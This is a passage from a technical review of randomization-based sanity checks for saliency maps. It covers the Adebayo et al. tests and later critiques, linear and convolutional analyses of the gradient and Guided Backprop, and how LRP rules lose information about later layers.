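Both maps are exactly right here, because with a baseline of zero, x_i u_i is the contribution of pixel i to the first model and x_i v_i is its contribution to the second. A black pixel contributes nothing to either model, whatever its weight. So a faithful method can produce similar maps of absolute values for two models whose weights are unrelated.

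Rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores instead of their sizes, makes the problem worse. In both absolute maps, all the black pixels tie for last and all the stroke pixels rank above them. If a fraction q of the pixels is black and the rest are equally bright, the rank correlation is 3q/(3q + (1 − q)²), which is 0.98 for q = 0.8.

### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v3 model trained on ImageNet and randomized its weights in 17 stages. They also trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. The two MNIST networks classified 98.7% and 99.2% of the test digits correctly. For the data randomization test, they trained these smaller architectures on shuffled labels until the networks matched more than 95% of the training labels, but accuracy on the test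 images was no better than chance.

They compared maps using four measures of similarity:

- Spearman's rank correlation of the signed scores.
- The same correlation after taking absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of an image.

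As a check, they compared real attribution maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average of every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did, so the researchers concluded that both pass. They concluded that Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, fail because their maps hardly changed at any stage. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the Guided Backprop maps with trained and with random weights were almost indistinguishable. Guided Backprop may be insensitive to the weights because it partly reconstructs the input image, as earlier theoretical work by Nie and colleagues suggested.

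For both input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients, signed and absolute scores led to opposite conclusions. The signed rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers of Inception v3 were randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. The linear model predicts this difference. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a fixed image by two random vectors and found that the image dominated the result, especially when most pixels were zero.

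The networks trained on shuffled labels produced a similar pattern. Many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained, and an analyst who looked only at the picture could have mistaken it for a legitimate explanation. The Guided Backprop maps changed visibly in this test, but most of the digit still had positive scores.

The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the measure. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 were among the least changed, close to those of Guided Backprop. This is likely because Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse and smooth, and two smooth heatmaps can match in many patches without highlighting the same places.

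### The dispute over signs and zero pixels

The research began with a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. It made the stronger claim that networks with random weights produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note About*, defending Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. They limited their reply to MNIST and said they weren't trying to show that attribution methods are trustworthy.

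One objection was that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so any two maps of the same image share all those zeros. The other objection was that the workshop paper had taken absolute values, which treats evidence for a class the same as evidence against it. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero as the weights were randomized.

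Sundararajan and Taly then compared absolute scores on the nonzero pixels only. The correlation dropped sharply when they randomized the output layer, but it levelled off at about 0.4. They suspected the remaining correlation came from the image, since Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input. When they multiplied digits by random vectors, the average correlation was 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437.

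Leaving out the black pixels removes the ties, but r still has a floor because the remaining pixels differ in brightness, so Var|x| in its formula isn't zero. If their brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then E|x| is 1/2, E[x²] is 1/3 and Var|x| is 1/12, which gives r ≈ 0.30 for Gaussian weights. The same calculation with ranks gives about 0.40. Real digits have a different spread of brightness, so we shouldn't expect an exact match with 0.424.

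| Rank correlation between two maps | Linear prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute random scores, half of them zero in both maps | 0.86 | above 0.8 |
| Absolute scores for digits, about 80% of pixels black | 0.98 | nearly 1 |
| Absolute scores for digits, nonzero pixels only | 0.40 | 0.424 |
| Signed scores for digits | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling the maps for display hides another difference, in the sum of the attributions. As Sundararajan and Taly randomized the network, the score for the original label approached zero, and so did the sum of the attributions, because Integrated Gradients is complete. But they had stretched each map to the full range of brightness, so the map for the random network looked as vivid as the one for the trained network.

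The reply shows that Integrated Gradients, as a list of numbers, depends on the weights, but it leaves open whether the pictures people look at do too. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that careless visualisation can lose the relevant information and that researchers need to study how viewers interpret the difference. The later, better-known paper reports signed and absolute correlations side by side.

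### Similar maps can both be right

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorts the model randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and the correct maps would then look alike. In the extreme case of a linear model and an image with a single nonzero pixel, input-times-gradient correctly marks that pixel for any nonzero weight.

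They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to classify the addition and another the digit, each with 99% accuracy. They also paired small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. A network reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs.

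Guided Backprop passed in all three cases. Its maps differed clearly from those of a random network, and in the tasks with two objects it highlighted the object that determined the label, as the gradient did. This refutes the claim that Guided Backprop is always independent of the model. However, the evidence is only example images judged by eye. A method can also highlight the right object without giving each pixel the right score. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods.

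Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. On three convolutional networks, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did worse in the randomization test than the gradient, input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients. But they did much better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. This doesn't show that Guided Backprop is faithful, since any method that finds the main object may do well on such a test, with or without the trained weights. The result doesn't count against the gradient either, since deletion tests measure contributions.

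The stronger part of their argument is that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower layers intact, so a faithful map still has to reflect what the lower layers do. If the lower layers' output doesn't depend on a patch of lake or grass, the network's output doesn't either, whatever the layers above compute. The correct score for that patch is therefore zero both before and after randomization.

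A linear model with two layers shows how much similarity this can cause. Let f(x) = v·(Wx), where W is the trained lower layer and v is the top layer. The gradient is Wᵀv. If v is standard Gaussian, the gradient for pixel i has a typical size equal to the length of column i of W, which holds the weights leaving that pixel. These column lengths replace brightness in the formula for r. If half the columns have length 3 and half have length 1, the absolute gradient maps for two random top layers correlate at about 0.26, even though both maps are exact and neither is multiplied by the image.

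Binder and colleagues prove a related result for ReLU networks. Suppose one group of active units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. If the weights above them are random and average zero, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive response is at most about 3%. Regions with strong activations therefore tend to dominate both the output and the map, even after the top layers' weights are randomized.

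Skip connections preserve even more when weights are randomized. In the linear model f(x) = v·(x + Wx), the gradient is v + Wᵀv, so randomizing W does not change the first term. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a 34-layer residual network, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct given that correlation.

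### Why noise scores well

If we ranked methods by how much their maps change, a method that returned random numbers without using the model would do extremely well, because two such maps would have a correlation of about zero. Binder and colleagues prove the corresponding result for SSIM, which contains the covariance between matching patches. If that covariance can't be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for independent noise.

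Scoring maps by their similarity before and after randomization gives noisy methods an unfair advantage. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks can resemble noise, so a low similarity may partly reflect how erratic the gradient is, and the score can't separate that from real dependence on the weights. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has any effect on the map, and not to rank the methods that pass. They don't dispute that changing the weights should change the explanation.

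### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the model randomization test. One of them, Smooth MPRT ("model parameter randomisation test"), averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it. It also starts the randomization at the bottom of the network, so that trained lower layers can't preserve the old pattern. The two-layer linear model supports this order, because if W consists of independent random weights, Wᵀv no longer contains anything specific to the trained pixel weights.

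On ImageNet, the averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look considerably worse but hardly affected Guided Backprop. The largest SSIM difference between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the convolutional network VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on an 18-layer residual network. Noise therefore accounts for part of the original ranking but apparently not most of it.

The other version, Efficient MPRT, compares the entropy of the two maps rather than their individual pixels. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the histogram, which is high when the scores are spread over many bins. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network's map to have higher entropy because the network's output is more uncertain, so they count a larger rise in entropy as better. Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient by this measure, the reverse of the 2018 result.

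A linear model shows a serious flaw in Efficient MPRT. Suppose we randomize the model by shuffling its weights among the pixels. The gradient map is exact before and after, and the two maps may be completely different. But they contain the same numbers in a different order, so their histograms have the same entropy, and the score, which measures the rise in entropy, is zero. Efficient MPRT relies on the additional assumption that randomizing a model raises the entropy of its explanations, which doesn't follow from the premise of the original test.

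Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and responded to large ones. A perfect test would score 1. All three versions scored between about 0.52 and 0.74, and the new ones usually scored somewhat higher, though the difference was not always significant. Every attribution method they examined, including Guided Backprop, changed to some degree when they randomized the model, so all of them pass if the test is treated as pass or fail.

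### How researchers use the test now

The test remains common despite these objections. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports it alongside deletion tests and tests of whether a map highlights the right object, because a method can score well on both even if its maps depend little on the model. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues also include it in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool that uses input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients to explain weather and ocean forecasts.

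Some recent studies still read too much into partial randomization. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier on 40 images from its apple classes. When it randomized the classifier layer and the last block below it, the SmoothGrad maps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The SmoothGrad correlation fell to 0.32 when the next group of blocks was also randomized, and to 0.26 for the whole network. The paper concludes that low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned, determines much of the SmoothGrad map, but the trained layers left intact are a better explanation for most of the initial similarity. Similarity caused by the image alone would have survived the further randomization.

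*GeoXplain* (2026) reports a similar sequence for Aurora, a large weather model. Attribution maps became weaker and less similar to the originals as the randomization moved from the output towards the input. They collapsed completely only once the randomization included the encoder and the layer that first processes the weather data.

The result can still depend on the choice of measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, a method that handles positive and negative parts of the network separately. The maps from before and after randomization had a rank correlation of about 1.00, which looks like a clear failure, but their SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56.

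Cosine similarity can mislead in the same way. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own attribution map, with no negative scores. After full randomization, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the two rankings of patches were negatively correlated. The top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would produce. The cosine was high because even unrelated maps have a high cosine when their scores are positive and nearly uniform. The expected cosine for such maps is roughly the squared average score divided by the average squared score. If the scores vary by 20% around their average, this is 1/1.04, or about 0.96.

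*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats an attribution method as a set of routes from the output back to the input and measures how far the distribution of routes changes. This distance distinguishes trained from randomized networks even when their maps look alike. Measuring it helps locate where the information disappears, but someone who sees only the map still can't recover that information.

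Randomization is perhaps most sensibly used as an experimental control. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) tests whether attribution maps for mammograms work less well when the breast tissue is dense. Such a difference could come from the image, the classifier or the attribution method. The study therefore repeats the analysis with randomized classifiers, and with a simple filter that marks small bright spots without using a classifier. If the gap is larger for an attribution method than for the filter, the image alone doesn't explain it.

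### What a pass and a failure show

Passing a randomization test shows that some information about the weights reaches the map, but not that the map represents them correctly. On a linear model, a method that returned −w would get the sign of every weight wrong, and another method might assign each weight to the wrong feature, yet both maps would change completely with the weights. The mistaken formula for Integrated Gradients that squares the inputs also passes when we compare signed scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes both randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient.

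Passing the data randomization test doesn't show that the highlighted features are related to the label either. The model for weighing flour has coefficients 1 and −1. Shuffling the recorded amounts of flour and refitting the model to many weighings brings both coefficients close to zero. The gradient map changes, so it passes the test. But the original map gives a large score to the empty bowl's weight, which is unrelated to the amount of flour.

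A complete failure is more informative, because a map that stays the same for every setting of the weights, including its signs and overall size, can't show what a particular model has learned. Guided Backprop came close to this on Inception v3, which is a good reason not to use it to debug such a network, even though it passes on specially designed tasks.

Partial similarity is much harder to interpret, because the correct maps of the two models may also be similar. For input-times-gradient on a linear model, we can calculate how similar they should be, which is about 0.58 for the absolute scores in the digit example and zero for the signed scores. We can't do this for a deep network, because we don't have the correct map for either the trained or the randomized version.

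## Convolutional layers: edge-like maps and rules that lose the weights

A network with a single convolutional layer is still simple enough to analyse by hand. Adebayo and colleagues did this to find out why so many attribution maps look like an outline of the image. Their network slides a single 3×3 kernel over a grey image, puts each response through a ReLU and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σ ReLU((w∗x)_ij)

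Here (w∗x)_ij is the kernel's response at position (i, j), and the sum runs over all positions.

### Outlines from a single kernel

A pixel away from the border lies under nine positions of the kernel and meets a different weight at each. A small change in the pixel changes each of the nine responses in proportion to the corresponding weight, but the change reaches the output only if that position's ReLU is on. Let a be 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The gradient is then

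∂l/∂x_ij = Σ a_(i+k, j+m) · w_km, with k and m each running from −1 to 1.

So the gradient at a pixel is the sum of whichever of the nine weights feed active ReLUs. In a uniform area all the responses are equal, so the ReLUs are all on or all off, and every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the responses differ, so the gradient can vary between pixels.

A one-dimensional version with the kernel (−1, 2, −1) is small enough to work out by hand. We assume that the image continues with the same values on both sides.

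| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, if a response of 0 counts as on | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, if a response of 0 counts as off | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

There are two answers because this kernel's weights sum to zero, so its response in a uniform area is exactly zero, where the ReLU has no derivative. Adebayo and colleagues count such a unit as on, while common software such as PyTorch counts it as off. The gradient marks the step under either convention.

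The kernel (−1, 3, −1) avoids this problem. For the image 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, only the third ReLU is off, and the gradient is (1, 2, −2, 2, 1, 1). A step from 1 to 500 gives the same map. A step from 1 to 1.5 switches no ReLU off, so the gradient is 1 everywhere and the edge doesn't appear. An ordinary edge detector would respond to all three steps, and more strongly to larger ones, whereas the gradient marks only the places where the activation pattern changes.

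Reversing the sign of every weight gives the kernel (1, −3, 1) and the map (0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0), which is the previous map lowered by 1. The outputs of the two networks differ by the sum of the responses, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and the gradient of that sum is the same at every interior pixel. The two maps therefore have a correlation of exactly 1, even though every weight has changed and both maps are correct.

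In the gradient of this network, the outlines show real differences in how strongly the output responds to each pixel, so Adebayo and colleagues' description of them as "visual artifacts" is misleading here. The outlines would mislead only someone who took them as evidence of training.

### Is convolution responsible?

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the convolutional structure causes the outlines. We can test this by removing the ReLU and keeping the convolution. Every response then contributes to the output, so the gradient at each interior pixel is the sum of the kernel's weights, whatever the image. This sum is 0 for the kernel (−1, 2, −1) and 1 for (−1, 3, −1).

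Convolution alone therefore can't produce outlines in a gradient map, because the gradient depends on the image only through the ReLU. The convolution makes that dependence local and, by using the same weights at every position, gives uniform areas a single value.

The outlines also depend on the final sum, which counts all positions equally. If an output layer instead multiplies each position by its own random weight of 1 or −1, the gradient for the kernel (−1, 3, −1) varies between −5 and 5 from pixel to pixel in a uniform area where every ReLU is on. This variation is enough to hide the step.

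This explains an apparent conflict with Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), who prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the gradient map of a random convolutional network approaches pure noise as the number of kernels grows. Their network also has one convolutional layer but ends in a fully connected layer with random weights instead of a plain sum.

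### Do the outlines survive in deeper networks?

Adebayo and colleagues also conjecture, without proving it, that "perhaps a similar principle applies" when convolutional layers are stacked.

Half of the argument carries over to some networks. A network treats all interior positions alike if every kernel moves one pixel at a time and the network ends in a sum over positions. Two interior pixels with identical surroundings then get the same gradient. But with L layers of 3×3 kernels, the relevant surroundings extend 2L pixels in each direction. For the argument to apply to a pixel in a ten-layer network, the image would have to be uniform over the 41 by 41 pixel square around it.

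The later evidence is mixed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the SmoothGrad map of the randomized Inception v3 network in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment as "a noisy edge detector" rather than complete noise. But Nie and colleagues found only noise in the raw gradient map of a random VGG-16, which ends in three fully connected layers. SmoothGrad's averaging may bring out a faint outline that the raw gradient hides, and the networks' different final layers may also matter.

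*ConwayNet* (2026) measured the effect on handwritten digits. In untrained networks without the paper's proposed mechanism, the average gradient was about 12 times as large on the digit as off it. Training reduced the ratio to about 3. The black background may account for much of the high ratio before training. If the biases start at zero, every response in a black area is exactly zero. Software that treats units with zero response as off then gives those pixels a gradient of zero, so the map marks the digit before the network has learned anything.

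*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports a deletion test on DeepLIFT maps from an early layer. Maps from a completely randomized network did slightly better than random noise, so the architecture alone contributes something. These results show that a recognisable map needn't come from training, but none of them establishes the conjecture for deep networks in general.

### Guided Backprop and DeconvNet on a linear model

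Guided Backprop and its predecessor DeconvNet produce much clearer outlines than the gradient, and for a different reason. Both follow the gradient computation except at ReLUs. Let z be a ReLU's input on the forward pass and R the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass.

| Method | The ReLU passes R down if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 |
| Guided Backprop | z > 0 and R > 0 |

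The dispute over what Guided Backprop returns on a linear model is about whether its definition requires ReLUs. Kindermans et al. and Nie et al. assume it doesn't, so both methods reduce to the gradient on a linear model. Kindermans et al. add that a linear model of a 28-by-28-pixel digit is a convolutional network with one kernel that covers the whole image.

On this reading, Guided Backprop is exact on every linear model, but only because its extra step never comes into play. To see what that step can do, write the linear function f(x) = 2x with two ReLUs:

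f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x)

The gradient is 2 on both sides of zero. At x = 1, Guided Backprop also returns 2. At x = −1, only the second ReLU is on, and the signal reaching it is −1. Guided Backprop sets this signal to zero and returns 0, as if the input had no effect. So its output depends on both the function and how the network implements it. An exact result on a model without ReLUs can't rule out this dependence.

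### How Guided Backprop recovers the image

Nie and colleagues worked out what the extra step does in a random network. Their network applies N kernels to every patch of the image, passes the responses through ReLUs and combines them in a fully connected output layer. All weights are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

Take one patch y. Let w_i be the i-th kernel and v_i the output weight that connects its response to the chosen class. The patch's part of the map is

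Σ h(v_i) · w_i, summed over the kernels with w_i·y > 0.

For the gradient, h(v) is just v. For Guided Backprop, h(v) is ReLU(v), because the method drops negative signals. If there are many kernels, the sum is close to N times its average. Since v and w are independent, this average is the product of two simpler ones:

- **The average of h(v).** This is 0 for the gradient, because positive and negative output weights cancel. For Guided Backprop it is c/√(2π), which is positive.
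- **The average kernel, counting a kernel that is off as zero.** The kernels that respond to y all point to y's side of the space. Their sideways components cancel, and what remains is (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖, which points exactly along the patch.

Guided Backprop therefore returns c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖ on average, which is a rescaled copy of the patch. Putting all the patches back in place gives approximately the original image. This result doesn't depend on the particular values of the weights, so it is the same for every class and every random draw. The gradient averages to zero, leaving only random fluctuations.

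An example with four kernels shows the tendency. Let the patch be (1, 0), and let the active kernels be (0.92, 0.38), (0.92, −0.38), (0.38, 0.92) and (0.38, −0.92), with output weights 1, −1, −1 and 1. The gradient is (0, −1.08), which is perpendicular to the patch. Guided Backprop keeps only the first and last kernels and returns (1.30, −0.54), which is within 23 degrees of the patch. Suppose a second class has the opposite output weights, so everything that favours one class counts against the other. The gradient reverses to (0, 1.08), but Guided Backprop returns (1.30, 0.54), which still points roughly along the patch.

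The formula's output is more accurately described as a copy of the image with its local contrast evened out than as "approximately the original image". The formula divides each patch by its length ‖y‖, so a dim patch comes back as strongly as a bright one. The proof removes this factor by assuming that all patches have the same length.

A small error in the proof for the gradient makes the covariance of the noise appear to depend slightly on the image. The proof treats an inactive kernel as if the ReLU had projected it onto the plane perpendicular to the patch, but such a kernel contributes nothing. With this corrected, the covariance is the same for every patch that isn't completely black.

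### Why convolution matters here

Convolution clearly helps image recovery because it keeps the patches small. The number of kernels needed for a good copy grows in proportion to the number of values in a patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer of 3×3 kernels on a colour image, where each patch has 27 values, needs at most a few thousand kernels for an error below 0.1. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes in all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, so the same formula gives roughly 15 million units.

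Their experiments are consistent with this. With 256 random kernels, Guided Backprop produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even when the researchers shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network gave a worse result than a convolutional layer with 64 kernels.

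DeconvNet fails to recover the image in the simple network because it ignores which ReLUs were on during the forward pass. It averages over all kernels instead of only those the patch activated, and that average is zero. Max-pooling restores the information about which ReLUs were on. It passes on only the largest response in each small window, which usually belongs to a unit that is on, and on the backward pass it returns the signal only to that position. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, the cat appeared in the DeconvNet map too.

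They argue that the same calculation applies to deeper random networks because the signal reaching the first layer still behaves approximately like independent, zero-mean noise. In a random VGG-16, both methods reproduced fine details of the photograph.

### What changes after training

Trained weights aren't random, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Nie and colleagues give an informal account instead. Trained kernels respond to a narrower range of patches, such as those containing edges. Patches that activate few kernels in early or later layers drop out of the map. The map is then a filtered copy of the image, sharper and with less background than the copy from a random network.

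Part of their explanation for why this copy barely depends on the class is weak. They show that two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar histograms of weights, and infer that the units' maps must be almost the same. But shuffling a unit's weights can change its map completely without changing the histogram.

The direct measurements are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backprop or DeconvNet, in both the trained and the random VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two stayed almost the same.

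They then mixed trained and random layers. With trained convolutional layers and random fully connected ones, Guided Backprop's map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, while randomizing one in the middle brought back much of the background. So the map contains information about the weights, but mainly those of the convolutional layers, and Nie and colleagues' description of the method as "unrelated to the network decisions" is somewhat too strong. The map shows which parts of the image get through the convolutional layers, but very little about how the network chooses between classes.

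This fits a correction to the randomization results. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, report that they confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' implementation of Guided Backprop. The bug kept the maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. The results still show that the map doesn't depend on the later layers, but they no longer show this for all layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still ranks the original result among the strongest empirical criticisms of Guided Backprop, and presents it as an observation, not a theorem.

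### Products of positive matrices

Sixt and colleagues found that several versions of LRP also lose information about the later layers, for a different mathematical reason. The clearest case is the z⁺ rule, in which each unit divides its relevance only among the inputs that contributed positively to it, in proportion to those contributions. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and LRP-α1β0 all use this rule.

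Unlike Guided Backprop, the z⁺ rule fails even on a linear model. Without its bias, the running example has contributions of (2, −3, 2) and an output of 1. The z⁺ rule splits the output between the two positive contributions and returns (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the feature with the largest contribution in magnitude gets a score of zero.

In a deep network, the rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose two units each divide their relevance between two units below. The first unit passes 70% to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes on 40% and 60%. The layer below then receives (0.7, 0.3) if all the relevance starts at the first unit, and (0.4, 0.6) if it all starts at the second. One more layer with the same proportions turns these into (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48).

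Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3. After ten layers the two results differ by about six millionths, and both are approximately (0.571, 0.429). By then the choice of starting unit makes no practical difference to the explanation, even if the two units stood for different classes.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Take an endless sequence of matrices without negative entries, bounded in size, that settles down to a limit. If no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are perpendicular, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives

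(cγᵀ)v = (γ·v)c.

The starting vector affects only the number γ·v. The result always points along c, so the later layers can change the size of the map and perhaps its sign, but not its pattern. People usually rescale maps before displaying them, which also removes differences in size.

The proof tracks the largest angle between the columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each column with a positive mixture of the old ones, which lies between them. The largest angle therefore can't grow, and under the theorem's conditions it shrinks to zero.

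Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) rotates every vector by 45 degrees and lengthens it, so two perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular through any number of such layers. The gradient is computed by multiplying by the network's weights with their signs intact, so it can retain information about the starting vector.

A theorem about infinite products doesn't show how quickly they converge in a 16-layer network, so Sixt and colleagues simulated random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. For non-negative matrices, the columns became identical to within the computer's rounding error after seven multiplications.

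The theorem also fits fully connected layers better than convolutional ones. Two positions far apart in a convolutional layer share no inputs, so their columns are perpendicular, which the theorem excludes. Relevance can still converge locally, with each position settling on a fixed pattern while the later layers determine how much relevance the position gets. Overlapping kernels gradually mix the positions. In ResNet-50, the last feature maps are only 7×7, so a few layers of 3×3 kernels mix nearly all the positions.

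### Which methods lose the later layers

| Method | On a linear model | On deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | exact weights | depends on the later layers |
| Basic LRP, DeepLIFT | exact contributions | depend on the later layers |
| Guided Backprop, DeconvNet | same as the gradient | mostly lose them, by recovering the image |
| z⁺ rule | drops negative contributions | loses them, by convergence to rank one |
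| LRP-α2β1 | distorts contributions | nearly loses them in measurements |

Basic LRP avoids this convergence because it is equivalent to input-times-gradient on a ReLU network. LRP-α2β1 scales the positive and negative contributions so that each group adds up to one, then counts the positive group twice and subtracts the negative group once. In the running example it returns (1, −1, 1) instead of (2, −3, 2). Its matrices contain negative entries, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but Sixt and colleagues found that the positive entries dominate enough for it to converge anyway. They observed the same for PatternAttribution, a method that learns from data which part of each unit's input is signal.

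DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, which could have led to the same problem, but its rule for linear layers lets the two interact. A negative contribution that passes back through a negative weight is counted as positive, and one that passes back through a positive weight is still counted as negative, so the signs of the weights continue to matter. To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the interaction. The altered DeepLIFT converged, as they had predicted.

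### How strong the effect is

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each. They placed two unrelated random vectors at a late layer, propagated both back towards the input and computed their cosine similarity along the way. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

Nearly all the modified rules, including Guided Backprop, reached at least 0.99, but basic LRP and DeepLIFT didn't. LRP-α5β4, which gives much more weight to negative contributions, converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were also noisier. The effect doesn't require great depth, since the median for LRP-α1β0 was above 0.999999 on the six-layer network.

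For convolutional layers, they computed the cosine separately at each position, so maps can still highlight different places when the cosine is near 1. To detect such differences, they also compared whole maps, using SSIM to measure the similarity between each image's map for the correct class and its map for a random class. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. When they randomized VGG-16 from the top down, the converging methods still produced similar maps even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers.

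One attempted fix uses basic LRP for the fully connected layers and an αβ rule for the convolutional ones. With this fix, the maps for VGG-16 changed when researchers randomized the network, but mostly in the brightness of each region. The details inside the regions stayed the same, which is what local convergence would produce. The fix didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer.

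*Playing the Network Backward* found related behaviour in a newer architecture, the image transformer ViT-B/16. After full randomization, the maps of a standard αβ rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 (in absolute value) with the originals, the highest of all the methods compared. On VGG-16, the correlation for a stabilised form of basic LRP was 0.341. The VGG-16 result isn't evidence of convergence, because basic LRP multiplies by the input, so the image alone can make two maps similar.

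### One explanation or two

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that a single mechanism explains both families. Guided Backprop and the z⁺ rule each remove terms that point away from the input, so what remains aligns with the input. They extend Nie and colleagues' theorem from normally distributed weights to any weights whose distribution favours no direction. For several layers, they show that if the weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a signal aligned with one layer's activations produces better alignment in the layer below than a random signal does.

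Random weights nearly meet these conditions, but the weights of a trained VGG-16 don't, and the alignment was weaker in that network. The account is therefore most convincing for untrained networks.

Zheng and colleagues also use an experiment to argue against the rank-one explanation. They argue that if later layers stop mattering, any change to those layers should leave the map unchanged. Replacing the weights with random ones preserved the maps, but setting most of the weights to zero didn't. For the zeroing test, they kept only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layers and only the first row and column of each kernel in the convolutional layers.

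This doesn't refute Sixt and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem excludes zero columns and perpendicular columns, and deleting almost all the weights tends to create both. But the experiment does show that the maps are insensitive to only some changes in the later layers.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports the rank-one explanation more than they suggest. They started the backward pass from either the 10% largest activations of a layer or the 10% smallest nonzero ones. The two maps differed when the pass started from an early layer but were nearly identical when it started from a late one. Zheng and colleagues use this to argue against Binder and colleagues' proposal that large activations dominate the maps. But for the z⁺ rule, convergence also predicts this result, since the starting point no longer matters after enough layers.

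Image recovery explains Guided Backprop's behaviour better than the rank-one theorem does. The theorem was never the main explanation, because Guided Backprop drops negative signals at each ReLU and so doesn't multiply by a fixed matrix. The two explanations are compatible, and neither mechanism can occur in a single-layer linear model.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that people used these methods for years without noticing the problem because most photographs in the standard datasets contain objects of only one class, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. When they applied LRP-α1β0 to a photograph containing both a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the maps for the two classes were almost identical.

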